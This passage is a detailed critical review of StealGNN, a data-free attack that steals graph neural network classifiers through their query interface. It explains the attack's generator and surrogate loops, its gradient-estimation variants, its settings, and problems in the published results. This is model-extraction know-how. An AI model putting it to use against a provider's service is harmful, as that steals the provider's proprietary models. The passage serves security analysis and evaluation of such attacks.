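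The procedure resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to imitate real examples by competing with a second network. Truong and colleagues point out that a GAN's generator usually has a fixed set of data to imitate, while the target here keeps changing, because the surrogate stops getting graphs wrong once it has trained on them.

StealGNN starts the generator and the surrogate with random weights and repeats these steps:

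1. The attacker freezes the surrogate and updates the generator twice. Each time, the generator makes a graph from new noise, and the attacker changes the generator's weights to increase disagreement.
2. The attacker freezes the generator and updates the surrogate five times, each time with a new graph and the victim's labels for its nodes.
3. The attacker returns to step 1 until the query budget runs out.

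Zhuang and colleagues ran 100 rounds, which they call a query budget of 100, though they sent the victim several 250-node graphs in each round. By default, the surrogate was a two-layer GCN with 256 hidden units (the numbers that a layer computes for each node), whatever the victim's architecture. The results were much worse with only 16 hidden units.

This loop is simpler than those in the attacks on image models. In one of those attacks, Kariyappa and colleagues store the victim's earlier answers and keep retraining the surrogate on them, since it otherwise tends to forget what it learned early in the attack. This technique, called experience replay, raised accuracy by 7.3% on average and required no extra queries. StealGNN's published algorithm instead uses each graph for one update and then generates another.

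StealGNN also has no term that encourages the generator to cover every class. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022) added one to their attack on image models in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*. They average the surrogate's predicted probabilities over a batch of generated images and penalise the generator if a few classes dominate. They argue that this is especially important with hard labels, because the surrogate may otherwise learn little about rare classes. OGB-Arxiv has 40 classes, so a graph of 250 nodes would contain only about six nodes per class even if the victim's answers were spread evenly.

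### Type I: estimating the victim's gradient

To increase disagreement, the attacker needs to know how the generator's loss *L* changes with the generator's weights *θ*. The chain rule splits this into two factors:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial G} \times \frac{\partial G}{\partial \theta}.$$

The factor on the right measures how the generated graph *G* changes with the generator's weights. The attacker can compute it exactly because they own the generator. The other factor measures how the loss changes with the graph, which depends on the victim's hidden weights.

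StealGNN's Type I attack estimates this missing factor by finite differences, with a formula that appears in *MAZE*. The attacker changes the input slightly in a random direction, queries the victim again and observes how much the loss has changed:

$$\hat\nabla L(G; u) = \frac{d\,\big(L(G+\varepsilon u) - L(G)\big)}{\varepsilon}\,u.$$

Here *u* is a random direction of length 1, *ε* is a small step, and *d* is now the number of values the attacker perturbs. The attacker averages the estimate over *m* directions.

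In a small example, the input has two values and the loss is *L*(*x*) = *x*<sub>1</sub>² + 2*x*<sub>2</sub>. At *x* = (1, 2), the loss is 5 and the true gradient is (2, 2). The example uses *ε* = 0.01 and two directions.

| Direction *u* | *L*(*x* + *εu*) | Change divided by *ε* | Times *d* = 2 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5.02804 | 2.804 | 5.607 | (3.36, 4.49) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 5.00406 | 0.406 | 0.813 | (0.65, −0.49) |
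| Average | | | | (2.01, 2.00) |

Neither estimate is accurate alone, but their average is almost exact because two perpendicular directions cover every possible change to two values. Zhuang and colleagues also use two directions, but their generated Cora graphs have 358,250 feature values. In a space that large, an estimate from two random directions is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about √(2/358,250), or 0.002.

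Such a weak estimate can still work. Truong and colleagues used a single direction for images with 3,072 values, and their surrogate reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against the victim's 95.5%. The estimate was poor, but its sign was always right, so following it increased the disagreement at least a little. When they reversed it at random half of the time, the surrogate's accuracy never rose above 20%.

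With *m* directions, each generator update needs *m* + 1 outputs from the victim, one for the original input and one for each changed copy. Type I with *m* = 2 therefore sends the victim three graphs per generator update. In the image attacks, the extra outputs were soft labels, which matters for the comparison with Type II.

### Type II: using the surrogate's gradient

The Type II attack avoids the estimate. The attacker queries the victim for labels, treats them as fixed and computes the gradient through the surrogate alone. The surrogate's gradient should approximate the victim's as the two models become more alike.

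This can find the victim's boundary even though the gradient contains no information about it, as an example with one feature shows. Suppose the victim assigns class 1 to every node with a feature value above 0.5 and class 0 to the rest, but the surrogate has learned a boundary of 0.7. Both models assign a generated node with a value of 0.8 to class 1.

The generator's update lowers the surrogate's probability for class 1, so the feature falls, say to 0.65. The victim still predicts class 1 but the surrogate now predicts class 0, and the surrogate can learn from the disagreement. If the next update lowers the feature to 0.45, the victim's prediction changes to class 0. The generator is then updated to make class 0 less likely under the surrogate, so the feature rises again. The feature moves back and forth around 0.5, where the victim's prediction changes. The surrogate's gradient and a fresh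 label from the victim at each step together produce this behaviour.

An untrained surrogate makes this harder. Truong and colleagues cite earlier work on distillation which claimed that a randomly initialised student can't give the generator a useful signal by itself. StealGNN starts with such a surrogate, and Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that Type II may learn more slowly at first. Sanyal and colleagues also send gradients through the surrogate, because they only have hard labels, but they train it on an initial set of images before it guides the generator. Their generator also has a different objective, which uses the surrogate to balance the classes and a separate network to keep the generated images close to a collection of unrelated or artificial pictures.

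### What can Type I learn from hard labels?

Type I should have an advantage over Type II, since it measures the victim's response to small changes in the input. If such a change moves the victim's probability for class 2 from 0.550 to 0.551, the attacker sees the difference with soft labels, but with hard labels the victim returns class 2 both times.

Zhuang and colleagues address this with label smoothing, which replaces a label such as (0, 1, 0) with something like (0.03, 0.94, 0.03). This gives every class some probability, but it can't restore the missing information because the smoothed values depend only on the hard label. Two graphs with the same hard labels get the same smoothed labels, however close one is to a boundary.

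This example is an inference from the formulas, not a result that Zhuang and colleagues report. Consider one node and two classes, ignoring smoothing. The victim labels the node class 1, and the surrogate gives class 1 a probability of 0.600. After a small change to the graph, the surrogate's probability is 0.601. If the victim's label is still class 1, the generator's loss for this node changes by log 0.601 − log 0.600, or about 0.0017, and all of that change comes from the surrogate. If the victim's label flips to class 0, to which the surrogate now gives 0.399, the loss changes by log 0.399 − log 0.600, or about −0.41, which is roughly 245 times as large in magnitude.

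So the victim contributes either nothing or a sudden jump. How often it jumps depends on *ε*, which Zhuang et al. describe only as small. Kariyappa et al. and Truong et al. both used 0.001. A step of that length, spread over the 358,250 feature values of a generated Cora graph, changes each value by about 0.0000017. Few nodes are likely to be close enough to a boundary for that to flip their labels, although with 250 nodes it could sometimes happen.

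Averaging the jumps over very many directions would show where the victim's boundaries are, because a smaller step makes a flip rarer but dividing by *ε* also makes its effect larger. Type I averages over only two directions, so most of its updates probably involve no flip. In those updates, the estimated gradient is just the surrogate's gradient measured along two random directions. Type II computes that gradient exactly from a single query.

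Rosenthal and colleagues give some support for this reading. They describe returning only the top class as a simple defence against attacks that rely on small changes in confidence, and they say that MAZE and the attack of Truong and colleagues estimate gradients from the victim's confidence values.

It also fits StealGNN's results. Zhuang and colleagues call Types I and II comparable. With a GCN victim, Cora and cosine edges, for example, the surrogates were 80.7% and 80.1% accurate. But this is weak evidence, because the accuracies would also be similar if Type I estimated the victim's gradient well. In the soft-label experiments of Kariyappa and colleagues, replacing the estimate with the true gradient improved accuracy by only 3.8% on average, and by a negligible amount with 30 million queries.

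Another possible explanation is the generator's low learning rate. Zhuang and colleagues trained both networks with Adam, which usually changes each weight by no more than about the learning rate per step. The surrogate's rate was 0.001, but the generator's was 0.000001. Over 100 rounds with two updates each, a generator weight would change by only about 0.0002. Truong and colleagues also used Adam for their generator, but started with a rate 500 times higher. Small changes to many weights can add up, but if the generator barely changes, it hardly matters whether its gradient comes from the victim or the surrogate.

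A generator whose weights barely change during training should perform much like an untrained one, but in StealGNN's experiments the untrained generator did far worse, at 69.8% on Cora with a GCN victim. The published learning rate may be a misprint, or the random graphs may have differed from the others in some way the paper doesn't describe. Counting how often the victim's labels changed between a graph and its altered copy would directly test whether Type I learned anything from the victim's gradient.

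Zhuang and colleagues recommend that an attacker use Type I when queries are plentiful and Type II when the provider limits them. But if the inference above is right, Type I has little advantage with hard labels even when queries are plentiful.

### Type III: two surrogates that disagree

The Type III attack trains two surrogates on the same generated graphs and the same answers. They start with different random weights, so they make somewhat different mistakes. The generator's loss rewards graphs on which their predictions differ:

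$$L_{M_G} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{Std}\big(P_{S_1,i},\,P_{S_2,i}\big).$$

Std is the standard deviation of the two surrogates' predictions for node *i*. If one surrogate gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5, the mean is 0.7, both values are 0.2 away from it, and

$$\mathrm{Std}(0.9,\,0.5) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(0.2^2 + 0.2^2\big)} = 0.2.$$

For two numbers, the standard deviation is half the difference between them. Some software divides by one less than the number of values and would give 0.28, but that only rescales the loss. With two classes, the probabilities for class 0 are 0.1 and 0.5, which also gives 0.2. Rosenthal and colleagues average over the classes as well as the examples, so this node would contribute −0.2 to the sum.

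If the surrogates choose different classes, at least one of them must disagree with the victim, and training on the victim's answer will correct it. The attacker can see this before sending a query, so they can update the generator without the victim's answers or an estimate of its gradient. This makes the method well suited to hard labels. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* trains an image generator on the same kind of disagreement.

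The loss only approximates this argument. If one surrogate gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.6, their outputs differ even though both choose class 1 and may well be right. More seriously, the loss is zero when both surrogates make the same mistake with the same confidence. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that training could get stuck this way, though they didn't see it happen.

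When the attack ends, the attacker keeps both surrogates and averages their probabilities. This complicates the comparison with Types I and II, which produce a single model. In the hard-label image experiments of Rosenthal and colleagues, the pair reached 87.9% on CIFAR-10 and 62.0% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The individual surrogates averaged 87.3% and 60.6%, so combining them added 0.6 and 1.5 points. Zhuang and colleagues attribute Type III's higher accuracy to more informative graphs, but in the main node-classification experiments with learned edges, it never led the better of the other two types by more than 1.2 points. Averaging two models might account for much of that lead. Zhuang and colleagues give no scores for the individual surrogates, so their results don't separate the two effects.

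*GraphIP-Bench* includes three data-free attacks derived from StealGNN and also numbers them I to III, but the two numberings don't correspond. The attacks in *GraphIP-Bench* differ in how the surrogate learns from the target model's answers, while StealGNN's types differ in how the generator learns.

| Number | StealGNN: source of the generator's gradient | Graphs sent to the victim per generator update | *GraphIP-Bench*: training of the surrogate |
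|---|---|---|---|
| I | Estimate from finite differences | 3 | Soft labels |
| II | Surrogate | 1 | Hard labels |
| III | Disagreement between two surrogates | 0 | Hard labels, with a loss for consistency between two surrogates |

### What the attacker must still know

A data-free attacker still needs some information about the service. The generator must produce the right number of features per node, which Zhuang and colleagues assume is given in the victim's specifications. The surrogate also needs one output for every class, and the provider will usually list the classes. If not, the attacker could count the different labels the victim returns, but would miss any class that the victim never assigns to a generated node.

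The attacker should also know what the features represent, or at least what values the service accepts. StealGNN submits decimals between −1 and 1. A service that expects a 0 or 1 for each word in a paper might reject them, and one that computes the features from the text would leave the attacker no way to submit them. If the service accepts the inputs, the attacker may not need to know how it preprocesses them. In an experiment by Rosenthal and colleagues, telling the attacker how the victim rescaled its images changed the surrogate's accuracy by only 0.1 points.

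The attack's largest assumption is that the service accepts whole graphs with arbitrary edges. Zhuang and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a bank that uses a GNN to detect fraud and keeps its transaction data secret. Such a bank would probably not let outsiders submit invented networks of accounts and payments. The learned adjacency matrix also has fractional edge weights, and many interfaces may accept only a list of links. The paper reports attacks on transductive victims too, but doesn't explain how a service that returns predictions only for its own nodes would process a generated graph.

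Finally, the attacker has to choose the settings. The best threshold was just below the point where the attack failed, and the width of the surrogate made a large difference. Zhuang and colleagues found good values by measuring accuracy on the real test data, which an attacker without data can't do. Rosenthal and colleagues note that a data-free attacker has no validation or test set, so can't tell when to stop training. Truong and colleagues warn that their query counts don't include tuning, and that accuracy can be sensitive to it. An attacker could reuse StealGNN's published settings, but those come from experiments where real data was available to check the results.

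## How closely do these surrogates match the victim?

StealGNN's surrogates were about as accurate as their victims on Cora and Pubmed but clearly worse on Amazon Computers, at least in the inductive setting. On OGB-Arxiv, the drop in accuracy depended on the victim's architecture.

For the three smaller datasets, Zhuang and colleagues used the same kind of split as Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018) in *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, with 20 nodes per class for training, 30 per class for validation and the rest for testing. That leaves 2,135 test papers on Cora, so one percentage point of accuracy is about 21 papers. OGB-Arxiv has about 29,000 validation papers and 48,000 test papers.

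Zhuang and colleagues tried victims with one to five layers and 16 to 256 hidden units, and kept whichever had the highest test accuracy. The victims returned hard labels, and the surrogate was the two-layer GCN with 256 hidden units described earlier. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds.

There are two baselines. The real-data baseline is a surrogate trained on the victim's answers to the real training data. The random-graph baseline is a surrogate trained on the victim's answers to graphs from an untrained generator. These are the 2024 results for a GCN victim in the inductive setting, with Type III and learned edges as the data-free attack:

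| Dataset | Measure | Victim | Real-data baseline | Random-graph baseline | Type III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Accuracy | 80.61% | 81.09% | 69.83% | 81.28% |
| | Fidelity | – | 92.84% | 81.79% | 93.79% |
| Pubmed | Accuracy | 76.76% | 77.06% | 62.78% | 76.85% |
| | Fidelity | – | 97.86% | 76.54% | 95.05% |
| Amazon Computers | Accuracy | 80.63% | 79.50% | 51.14% | 70.21% |
| | Fidelity | – | 87.34% | 63.85% | 83.64% |
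| OGB-Arxiv | Accuracy | 66.75% | 63.51% | 49.73% | 62.87% |
| | Fidelity | – | 85.93% | 68.59% | 80.81% |

The other two victims show a similar pattern, except on OGB-Arxiv. The next table gives the Type III surrogate's accuracy minus the victim's, in points. The differences come from the raw accuracies, because a few of the printed ones are wrong. (For the GCN victim on Pubmed, for example, the paper has +0.22 instead of +0.09.)

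| Victim | Cora | Pubmed | Amazon Computers | OGB-Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | +2.12 | +0.74 | −6.89 | −2.34 |
| GCN | +0.67 | +0.09 | −10.42 | −3.88 |
| GraphSAGE | +2.22 | +0.02 | −8.69 | −10.63 |

### Accuracy and fidelity on OGB-Arxiv

The GCN victim's surrogate on OGB-Arxiv was only 3.9 points less accurate than the victim, but the two models disagreed on 19.2% of the test papers. The accuracy gap is smaller because a disagreement lowers the surrogate's accuracy only if the victim was right. The victim was wrong on a third of the test papers, and with 40 classes the surrogate can easily predict a different wrong class. On Amazon Computers, the models disagreed on 16.4% of the products and the surrogate was 10.4 points less accurate, so in most disagreements the victim was right and the surrogate was wrong.

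Some of the disagreement between surrogate and victim on OGB-Arxiv also occurs with real data. Generated graphs lower accuracy by 0.6 points and fidelity by 5.1 points relative to the real-data baseline.

Shen and colleagues found correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between accuracy and fidelity in their own experiments, and suggested that an attacker who wants fidelity could concentrate on accuracy. That would be poor advice on OGB-Arxiv, where the loss of accuracy ranged from 2.3 to 10.6 points across the three victims while fidelity stayed between 78.3% and 80.8%.

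The OGB-Arxiv victims were also weak. Zhuang and colleagues' GCN victim reached 66.75% accuracy and their GAT victim 54.66%. *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020), which introduced the dataset, reports 71.74% for a GCN and 55.50% for a network that ignores edges. Zhuang and colleagues call their split random, although the benchmark's official split is by publication date. If it really was random, the low scores are even harder to understand, because the benchmark's GCN reached 73.54% on a random split. The GAT victim's surrogate came within 2.3 points of its victim, but its 52.3% accuracy was lower than that of the benchmark's network that ignores edges.

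### The gap on Amazon Computers

The gap of seven to ten points on Amazon Computers almost vanishes in the transductive experiments. Zhuang and colleagues give no victim accuracies for that setting, so this table compares the Type III surrogate with the real-data baseline:

| Victim | Inductive: real data | Inductive: Type III | Transductive: real data | Transductive: Type III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
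| GAT | 79.20% | 73.20% | 83.72% | 83.56% |
| GCN | 79.50% | 70.21% | 83.41% | 83.72% |
| GraphSAGE | 79.61% | 70.55% | 83.29% | 82.62% |

The large loss for the GraphSAGE victim on OGB-Arxiv also disappears in the transductive setting, where the Type III surrogate was 0.8 points above the real-data baseline. It was 6.8 points below the baseline in the inductive setting.

Zhuang and colleagues don't explain the gap or comment on its disappearance. They call the results of all three attacks promising and take the transductive results as further evidence that StealGNN is versatile.

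On Amazon Computers, the GCN victim has two layers and 256 hidden units, the same as the surrogate, so an architecture mismatch can't be the reason, at least for that victim.

Occasional failed runs don't explain the low accuracy either. Zhao and colleagues found that surrogates from their hard-label attack often predicted the same class for every product in this dataset. But one such run out of five would have produced a very large standard deviation, and the Type III surrogate's was only 0.66 points. Missing the same few classes in every run could lower accuracy with little spread, and Zhuang and colleagues give no results by class that would rule this out.

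Graph density is a more obvious possible explanation, since the surrogate learns from graphs with almost no edges and then has to classify products with dozens of neighbours.

In the results of Shchur and colleagues, edges helped at least as much in classifying Cora's papers as in classifying Amazon Computers' products, so their importance doesn't seem to explain why Amazon Computers has a gap and Cora doesn't. On Amazon Computers, their GCN was 82.6% accurate and their best model without edges was 64.1% accurate. On Cora, the figures were 81.5% and 58.2%.

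None of these explanations accounts for the transductive results, which use the same products and purchases. In the transductive setting, even the untrained generator produced a surrogate with 72.1% accuracy for the GCN victim, more than the trained generator achieved in the inductive setting. The experiments must have differed in some other way, which apparently mattered more than training the generator.

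Zhuang and colleagues don't say which nodes and edges the victim saw during training in each setting, or whether the transductive surrogate had any access to the real graph. Such access would make the results look much better than a data-free attacker could expect. In *Dagger*, Song, Jia and Palanisamy (2026) report this kind of problem in the released code of two other attacks, by Wu and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, but they don't report it for StealGNN.

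### Victims with more training data

Zhuang and colleagues also trained GCN victims on 60% of the nodes, with 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The last column repeats the differences from the main experiments.

| Dataset | Victim | Type III | Difference | Difference with the main split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 88.72% | 88.14% | −0.58 | +0.67 |
| Pubmed | 89.59% | 88.72% | −0.87 | +0.09 |
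| Amazon Computers | 85.46% | 78.35% | −7.11 | −10.42 |
| OGB-Arxiv | 69.58% | 67.33% | −2.25 | −3.88 |

The surrogates improved along with their victims, although the attacker still had no real data. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that surrogates learn more from better victims. This seems right but incomplete. On Amazon Computers, the surrogate gained even more than the victim (8.1 points against 4.8), but surrogates no longer beat their victims on any of the four datasets.

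### Link prediction

For link prediction, Zhuang and colleagues report only accuracy. They left out OGB-Arxiv because they ran out of memory. The victim accuracies in this table come from the paper's appendix:

| Victim | Dataset | Victim accuracy | Real-data baseline | Random-graph baseline | Type III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | Cora | 84.24% | 89.30% | 75.32% | 89.45% |
| | Pubmed | 63.04% | 65.70% | 50.21% | 66.25% |
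| | Amazon Computers | 81.84% | 84.64% | 66.79% | 80.02% |
| GCN | Cora | 89.70% | 89.59% | 80.12% | 90.65% |
| | Pubmed | 88.10% | 87.72% | 72.85% | 88.12% |
| | Amazon Computers | 93.84% | 90.70% | 80.68% | 87.48% |
| GraphSAGE | Cora | 92.47% | 91.15% | 77.25% | 90.59% |
| | Pubmed | 86.91% | 87.90% | 75.60% | 87.43% |
| | Amazon Computers | 86.42% | 90.38% | 71.10% | 84.78% |

The victim accuracies for GAT are doubtful. The differences between surrogate and victim printed in the main table imply victim accuracies of 89.68%, 70.37% and 82.75%, up to seven points higher than those in the appendix. The Type III surrogate on Cora was 0.2 points worse than its victim according to the main table, but 5.2 points better if the appendix is right. Some of the other printed differences are also wrong. For example, the Type III surrogate of the GCN victim on Amazon Computers lost 6.36 points, not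 5.36.

The real-data baseline is a safer comparison because it doesn't depend on the victim's accuracy. On Cora and Pubmed, the Type III surrogate was within about one point of that baseline for all three victims. On Amazon Computers, it was 3 to 6 points worse. Amazon Computers is therefore difficult for link prediction too, though less so than for node classification.

### Architecture, graph size and edge threshold

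Since the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture, Zhuang and colleagues tested the Type I attack with cosine edges on all nine combinations of GAT, GCN and GraphSAGE as victim and surrogate. They considered the surrogates usable in every combination and found GCN surrogates the most reliable. The main results are consistent with this, at least for Cora, where the GCN surrogates from Type III had a fidelity of 93% to 94% for all three victims.

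The finding that 50 generated nodes are enough comes only from Cora and Pubmed. These datasets have seven and three classes, so 50 nodes can include several from each class, though accuracy on Pubmed tended to rise with larger graphs. It is not known whether more than 250 nodes would help on Amazon Computers or OGB-Arxiv, where the surrogates fell short.

Zhuang and colleagues argue that low edge thresholds do harm because very dense generated graphs differ too much from the real data. That makes sense for Cora, but Amazon Computers is itself dense. If each node's 767 generated features were independent random numbers centred on zero, a threshold of about 0.04 would give the 250 nodes an average of around 37 neighbours each, as in the real graph. At the chosen threshold of 0.1, the average would be less than one. So on Amazon Computers, the attack seems to have worked better with graphs much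 sparser than the real one.

### Do surrogates beat their victims because generated data are cleaner?

The inductive setting has 27 data-free surrogates per dataset, covering all three attack types and all three ways of adding edges. Of these, 25 were more accurate than their victims on Cora, 14 on Pubmed, and none on Amazon Computers or OGB-Arxiv. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the generator's data are better suited to training a surrogate because they are cleaner than real data, which contain inconsistencies and inaccuracies.

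Many of these margins are too small to need an explanation. For the GCN victim on Cora, the Type III surrogate's lead of 0.67 points amounts to about 14 papers and is smaller than the standard deviation of the victim's accuracy (0.74). The lead of 0.09 points on Pubmed is less than half of the victim's standard deviation there. The margins are clearly larger than the variation between runs only for the GAT and GraphSAGE victims on Cora, where they are 2.12 and 2.22 points, with standard deviations between 0.5 and 0.8.

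Even these margins may depend on the split. Shchur and colleagues trained GCNs on 100 random splits, and the standard deviation was 1.3 points on Cora and 2.9 on Pubmed. The GCN victim's standard deviation on Pubmed was only 0.20, which suggests that Zhuang and colleagues used a single split for all their runs. The split can also change which model does better. Shchur and colleagues' GAT was 0.9 points better than their GCN on one split of Cora and 1.1 points worse on another. The choice of split could therefore explain part of a GCN surrogate's two-point lead over a GAT victim.

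To support the noise explanation, Zhuang and colleagues cite a study by Shen and colleagues, which addresses a narrower question. Shen and colleagues kept the real node features and compared real edges with learned ones. The learned edges sometimes gave better surrogates, possibly because the real edges were noisy or incomplete. This doesn't show that invented nodes are cleaner than real ones. Shen and colleagues' surrogates also beat the victims in only three of the 108 comparisons in their two main sets of results.

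A surrogate can outperform its victim without any generated data. In *Extract the Knowledge of Graph Neural Networks and Go Beyond it* (2021), a student trained on the real Cora graph reached 85.76%, compared with 82.44% for its GCN teacher. The paper attributes the gain to the student's design, which builds in prior knowledge about structure and features. In *Data-Free Adversarial Knowledge Distillation for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), by Zhuang and several co-authors of StealGNN, students trained on the teacher's own data came close to the teacher or beat it, and the paper credited the use of that real data.

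The surrogate's architecture probably explains part of the lead on Cora. The GCN victim in the first table was 1.05 points more accurate than the GAT victim and 1.28 points more accurate than the GraphSAGE victim, which is about half of the surrogate's lead over each. Learning from a different kind of model may help too. In *Boosting Graph Neural Networks via Adaptive Knowledge Distillation* (2022), students did better with a teacher of a different architecture in 18 of 21 settings.

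The amount of data also differs. Over 100 rounds with five updates each, a surrogate trains on 125,000 generated nodes labelled by the victim, while Cora's training set has 140 labelled papers. An advantage over the real-data baseline could therefore come from having more examples, even if each is less useful than a real paper.

The noise explanation also fits poorly with the results on Amazon Computers. Surrogates trained on generated data were 6 to 9 points less accurate than those trained on real products, which would be unexpected if generated data were generally cleaner. In link prediction on the same dataset, only the surrogate trained on real data beat the GraphSAGE victim, by 4.0 points.

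## How much real data gives the same accuracy as generated graphs?

The comparisons so far were between generated graphs and all of the real training data. Zhuang and colleagues also varied the share of real training data from 0% to 100% and plotted the surrogate's accuracy as a red curve, with a separate plot for each of the four datasets. The data-free attack uses no real data, so its accuracy appears as a horizontal line.

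The crossing point is the percentage at which the curve reaches that line. If it were 60%, an attacker with 60% of the real training data would get a surrogate as accurate as StealGNN's, and an attacker with more would get a more accurate one. A higher crossing point means the generated graphs replace more real data.

Zhuang and colleagues conclude that matching their attack takes "a substantial proportion of real data", which could mean 40% or 95%. Neither their text nor the caption gives the four percentages, but the paper's result tables narrow them down somewhat by showing where each curve should end.

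### What the results at 100% imply

At 100%, the curve should reach the accuracy of the real-data baseline. This table shows the accuracy of the Type III attack with learned edges minus that baseline, using the 2024 results for a GCN victim in the inductive setting. The last column assumes that more real data never makes the surrogate worse.

| Dataset | Type III minus real data, in points | Standard error | Crossing point |
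|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | +0.19 | 0.32 | None |
| Pubmed | −0.21 | 0.25 | Below 100% |
| OGB-Arxiv | −0.64 | 0.40 | Below 100% |
| Amazon Computers | −9.29 | 0.42 | Below 100% |

The standard errors are rough estimates from the published standard deviations over five runs. For Cora, these are 0.69 and 0.21, which gives a standard error of √((0.69² + 0.21²)/5) = 0.32.

On Cora, the rising curve for real data ends below the line for generated graphs. Taken literally, this means that even all of the real training data would not match the generated graphs. However, the difference of 0.19 points is about 4 papers out of 2,135 and smaller than its standard error, so another five runs could easily reverse it. The same is true on Pubmed, where the data-free attack is slightly behind. The results therefore don't settle whether the curve crosses the line on either dataset.

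On OGB-Arxiv there probably is one, and on Amazon Computers there almost certainly is. The standard errors only cover the randomness of training, though, not the choice of training nodes. Shchur and colleagues found with 100 random splits that this choice can matter more.

The data-free attack is almost as accurate as the real-data baseline on Pubmed and OGB-Arxiv, but the crossing points could still be well below 100%. If accuracy stops improving once the attacker has half of the real data, the curve could come within 0.2 points of its final value and cross the line at 50%.

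### How the shape of the curve matters

The simplest assumption is that accuracy rises in a straight line from *a*<sub>0</sub> at 0% to *a*<sub>100</sub> at 100%. If *T* is the accuracy of the data-free attack, the crossing point is

$$p^* = 100\% \times \frac{T - a_0}{a_{100} - a_0}.$$

This calculation requires an accuracy for 0% real data. One candidate is the accuracy of the random-graph baseline, the surrogate trained on graphs from an untrained generator. For Amazon Computers, the formula then gives (70.21 − 51.14)/(79.50 − 51.14), or 67%. But a surrogate with no training data would guess among ten classes and be right about 10% of the time. Using 10% as the starting accuracy raises the crossing point to 87%.

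Accuracy usually rises quickly at first and then more slowly. Zhao and colleagues give actual numbers for such a curve, from their version of Attack-0 on Cora. The attacker has real features and edges, and the query budget varies:

| Share of the full query budget | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate accuracy | 67.4% | 75.4% | 79.7% | 80.8% | 81.7% |

A tenth of the budget was enough to reach 92% of the final accuracy. An accuracy curve like this lies above the straight line between its endpoints, so it reaches any given accuracy with a smaller budget than the line would.

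The next table shows how much earlier that could be. The middle column uses straight lines that start from the random-graph baseline. For each dataset, the last column rescales the Attack-0 curve to end at StealGNN's real-data baseline and connects its points with straight lines. These values are calculated from assumed curve shapes, not read from StealGNN's plots.

| Dataset | Straight line | Same shape as the Attack-0 curve |
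|---|---|---|
| Cora | No crossing | No crossing |
| Pubmed | 99% | 88% |
| OGB-Arxiv | 95% | 54% |
| Amazon Computers | 67% | 8% |

Amazon Computers has the clearest evidence for a crossing point, but also the widest range. The data-free surrogate reached 88% of the real-data baseline's accuracy, and the Attack-0 curve passes that level between 5% and 10% of the budget. If StealGNN's real-data curve for this dataset had the same shape, training on about 16 of the 200 labelled products, a small proportion, would match the accuracy obtained with the generated graphs.

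There is no particular reason to expect that exact shape, because Zhao and colleagues use smaller models and measure their budget relative to the size of the test set, not the training data. They describe their full budget as comparable to that of Wu and colleagues' original experiments, which used about 680 answers for Cora. On that basis, StealGNN's 140 labelled Cora papers would be only about a fifth of the full budget, where the Attack-0 curve is still rising. OGB-Arxiv's 90,000 labelled papers are more likely to reach the flat part.

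### Why a flat curve gives an imprecise answer

The crossing point can be very sensitive to small errors in accuracy, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that accuracy rises from 80.0% with half of the real data to 80.8% with all of it. That is 0.8 points of accuracy for 50 percentage points of real data, or 0.016 points per percentage point. If the data-free attack is 80.05% accurate, the crossing point is

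$$50 + \frac{80.05 - 80.0}{0.016} \approx 53\%.$$

The error in the crossing point is the error in accuracy divided by the slope of the curve. The error of 0.7 points in accuracy therefore moves the crossing point by 0.7/0.016, or about 44 percentage points. If the measured accuracy of the data-free attack had been 0.7 points higher, at 80.75%, the crossing point would be 97%.

An error of 0.7 points is realistic for a single run, since the standard deviation of the real-data baseline on Cora was 0.69. Averaging over five runs reduces the error, but Cora's standard error of 0.32 would still move the hypothetical crossing point by about 20 percentage points, for example from 60% to 80% of the real data.

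With real results, the estimate can be nearly as sensitive to small differences in accuracy. With the full query budget, the three data-free attacks that Zhao and colleagues tested reached 80.7%, 80.6% and 81.6% accuracy on Cora. The Attack-0 curve reaches those accuracies at 48%, 45% and 94% of the budget, respectively. The third attack is only about one percentage point more accurate than the other two, but Attack-0 needs about twice as much of the budget to match it.

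The same error shifts StealGNN's crossing points much less where the curve is steep. Attack-0 gained 4.3 points between 10% and 25% of the budget. An error of 0.7 points would shift a crossing there by 2.4% of the full budget, which is about 17 answers if the full budget is 680.

A noisy curve can also cross the data-free attack's line more than once. In the version of Attack-1 that Zhao and colleagues ran on Cora, accuracy was 81.5% at a quarter of the budget, 80.8% at half and 82.3% at the full budget. The line for a data-free attack with 81.2% accuracy would cross this curve three times. Something similar could happen on StealGNN's Cora plot if a lucky subset of the real data lifted the curve above the line before it fell back.

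### Which attack and which victim?

Zhuang and colleagues don't say in their description of the experiment which of StealGNN's attacks the horizontal line represents. It could be Type III with learned edges, which they consider their strongest attack, or Type I with cosine edges, which they used in two other experiments in the same part of the paper, on the architectures of the victim and the surrogate.

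With that attack instead, Cora would have a crossing after all, because the attack's surrogate was 80.68% accurate there, 0.41 points below the real-data baseline. The straight-line estimate would fall from 95% to 84% on OGB-Arxiv, but by only one or two percentage points on Pubmed and Amazon Computers.

The victim's architecture is also unclear. With GAT and GraphSAGE victims, the Type III surrogate beat the real-data baseline on both Cora and Pubmed, by 0.86 and 0.49 points on the latter. A real-data accuracy curve that rises with the amount of data would then not reach the surrogate's accuracy on either dataset. With a GraphSAGE victim on OGB-Arxiv, the Type III surrogate was 6.8 points below the baseline, and the straight-line estimate is only 56%.

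Zhuang and colleagues say that their model experiments are inductive by default, so the setting is clear. In their transductive results for a GCN victim, Type III was slightly more accurate than the real-data baseline on all four datasets, including Amazon Computers, so none of the four rising real-data curves would reach the Type III line in that setting.

### What is a percentage of the real data?

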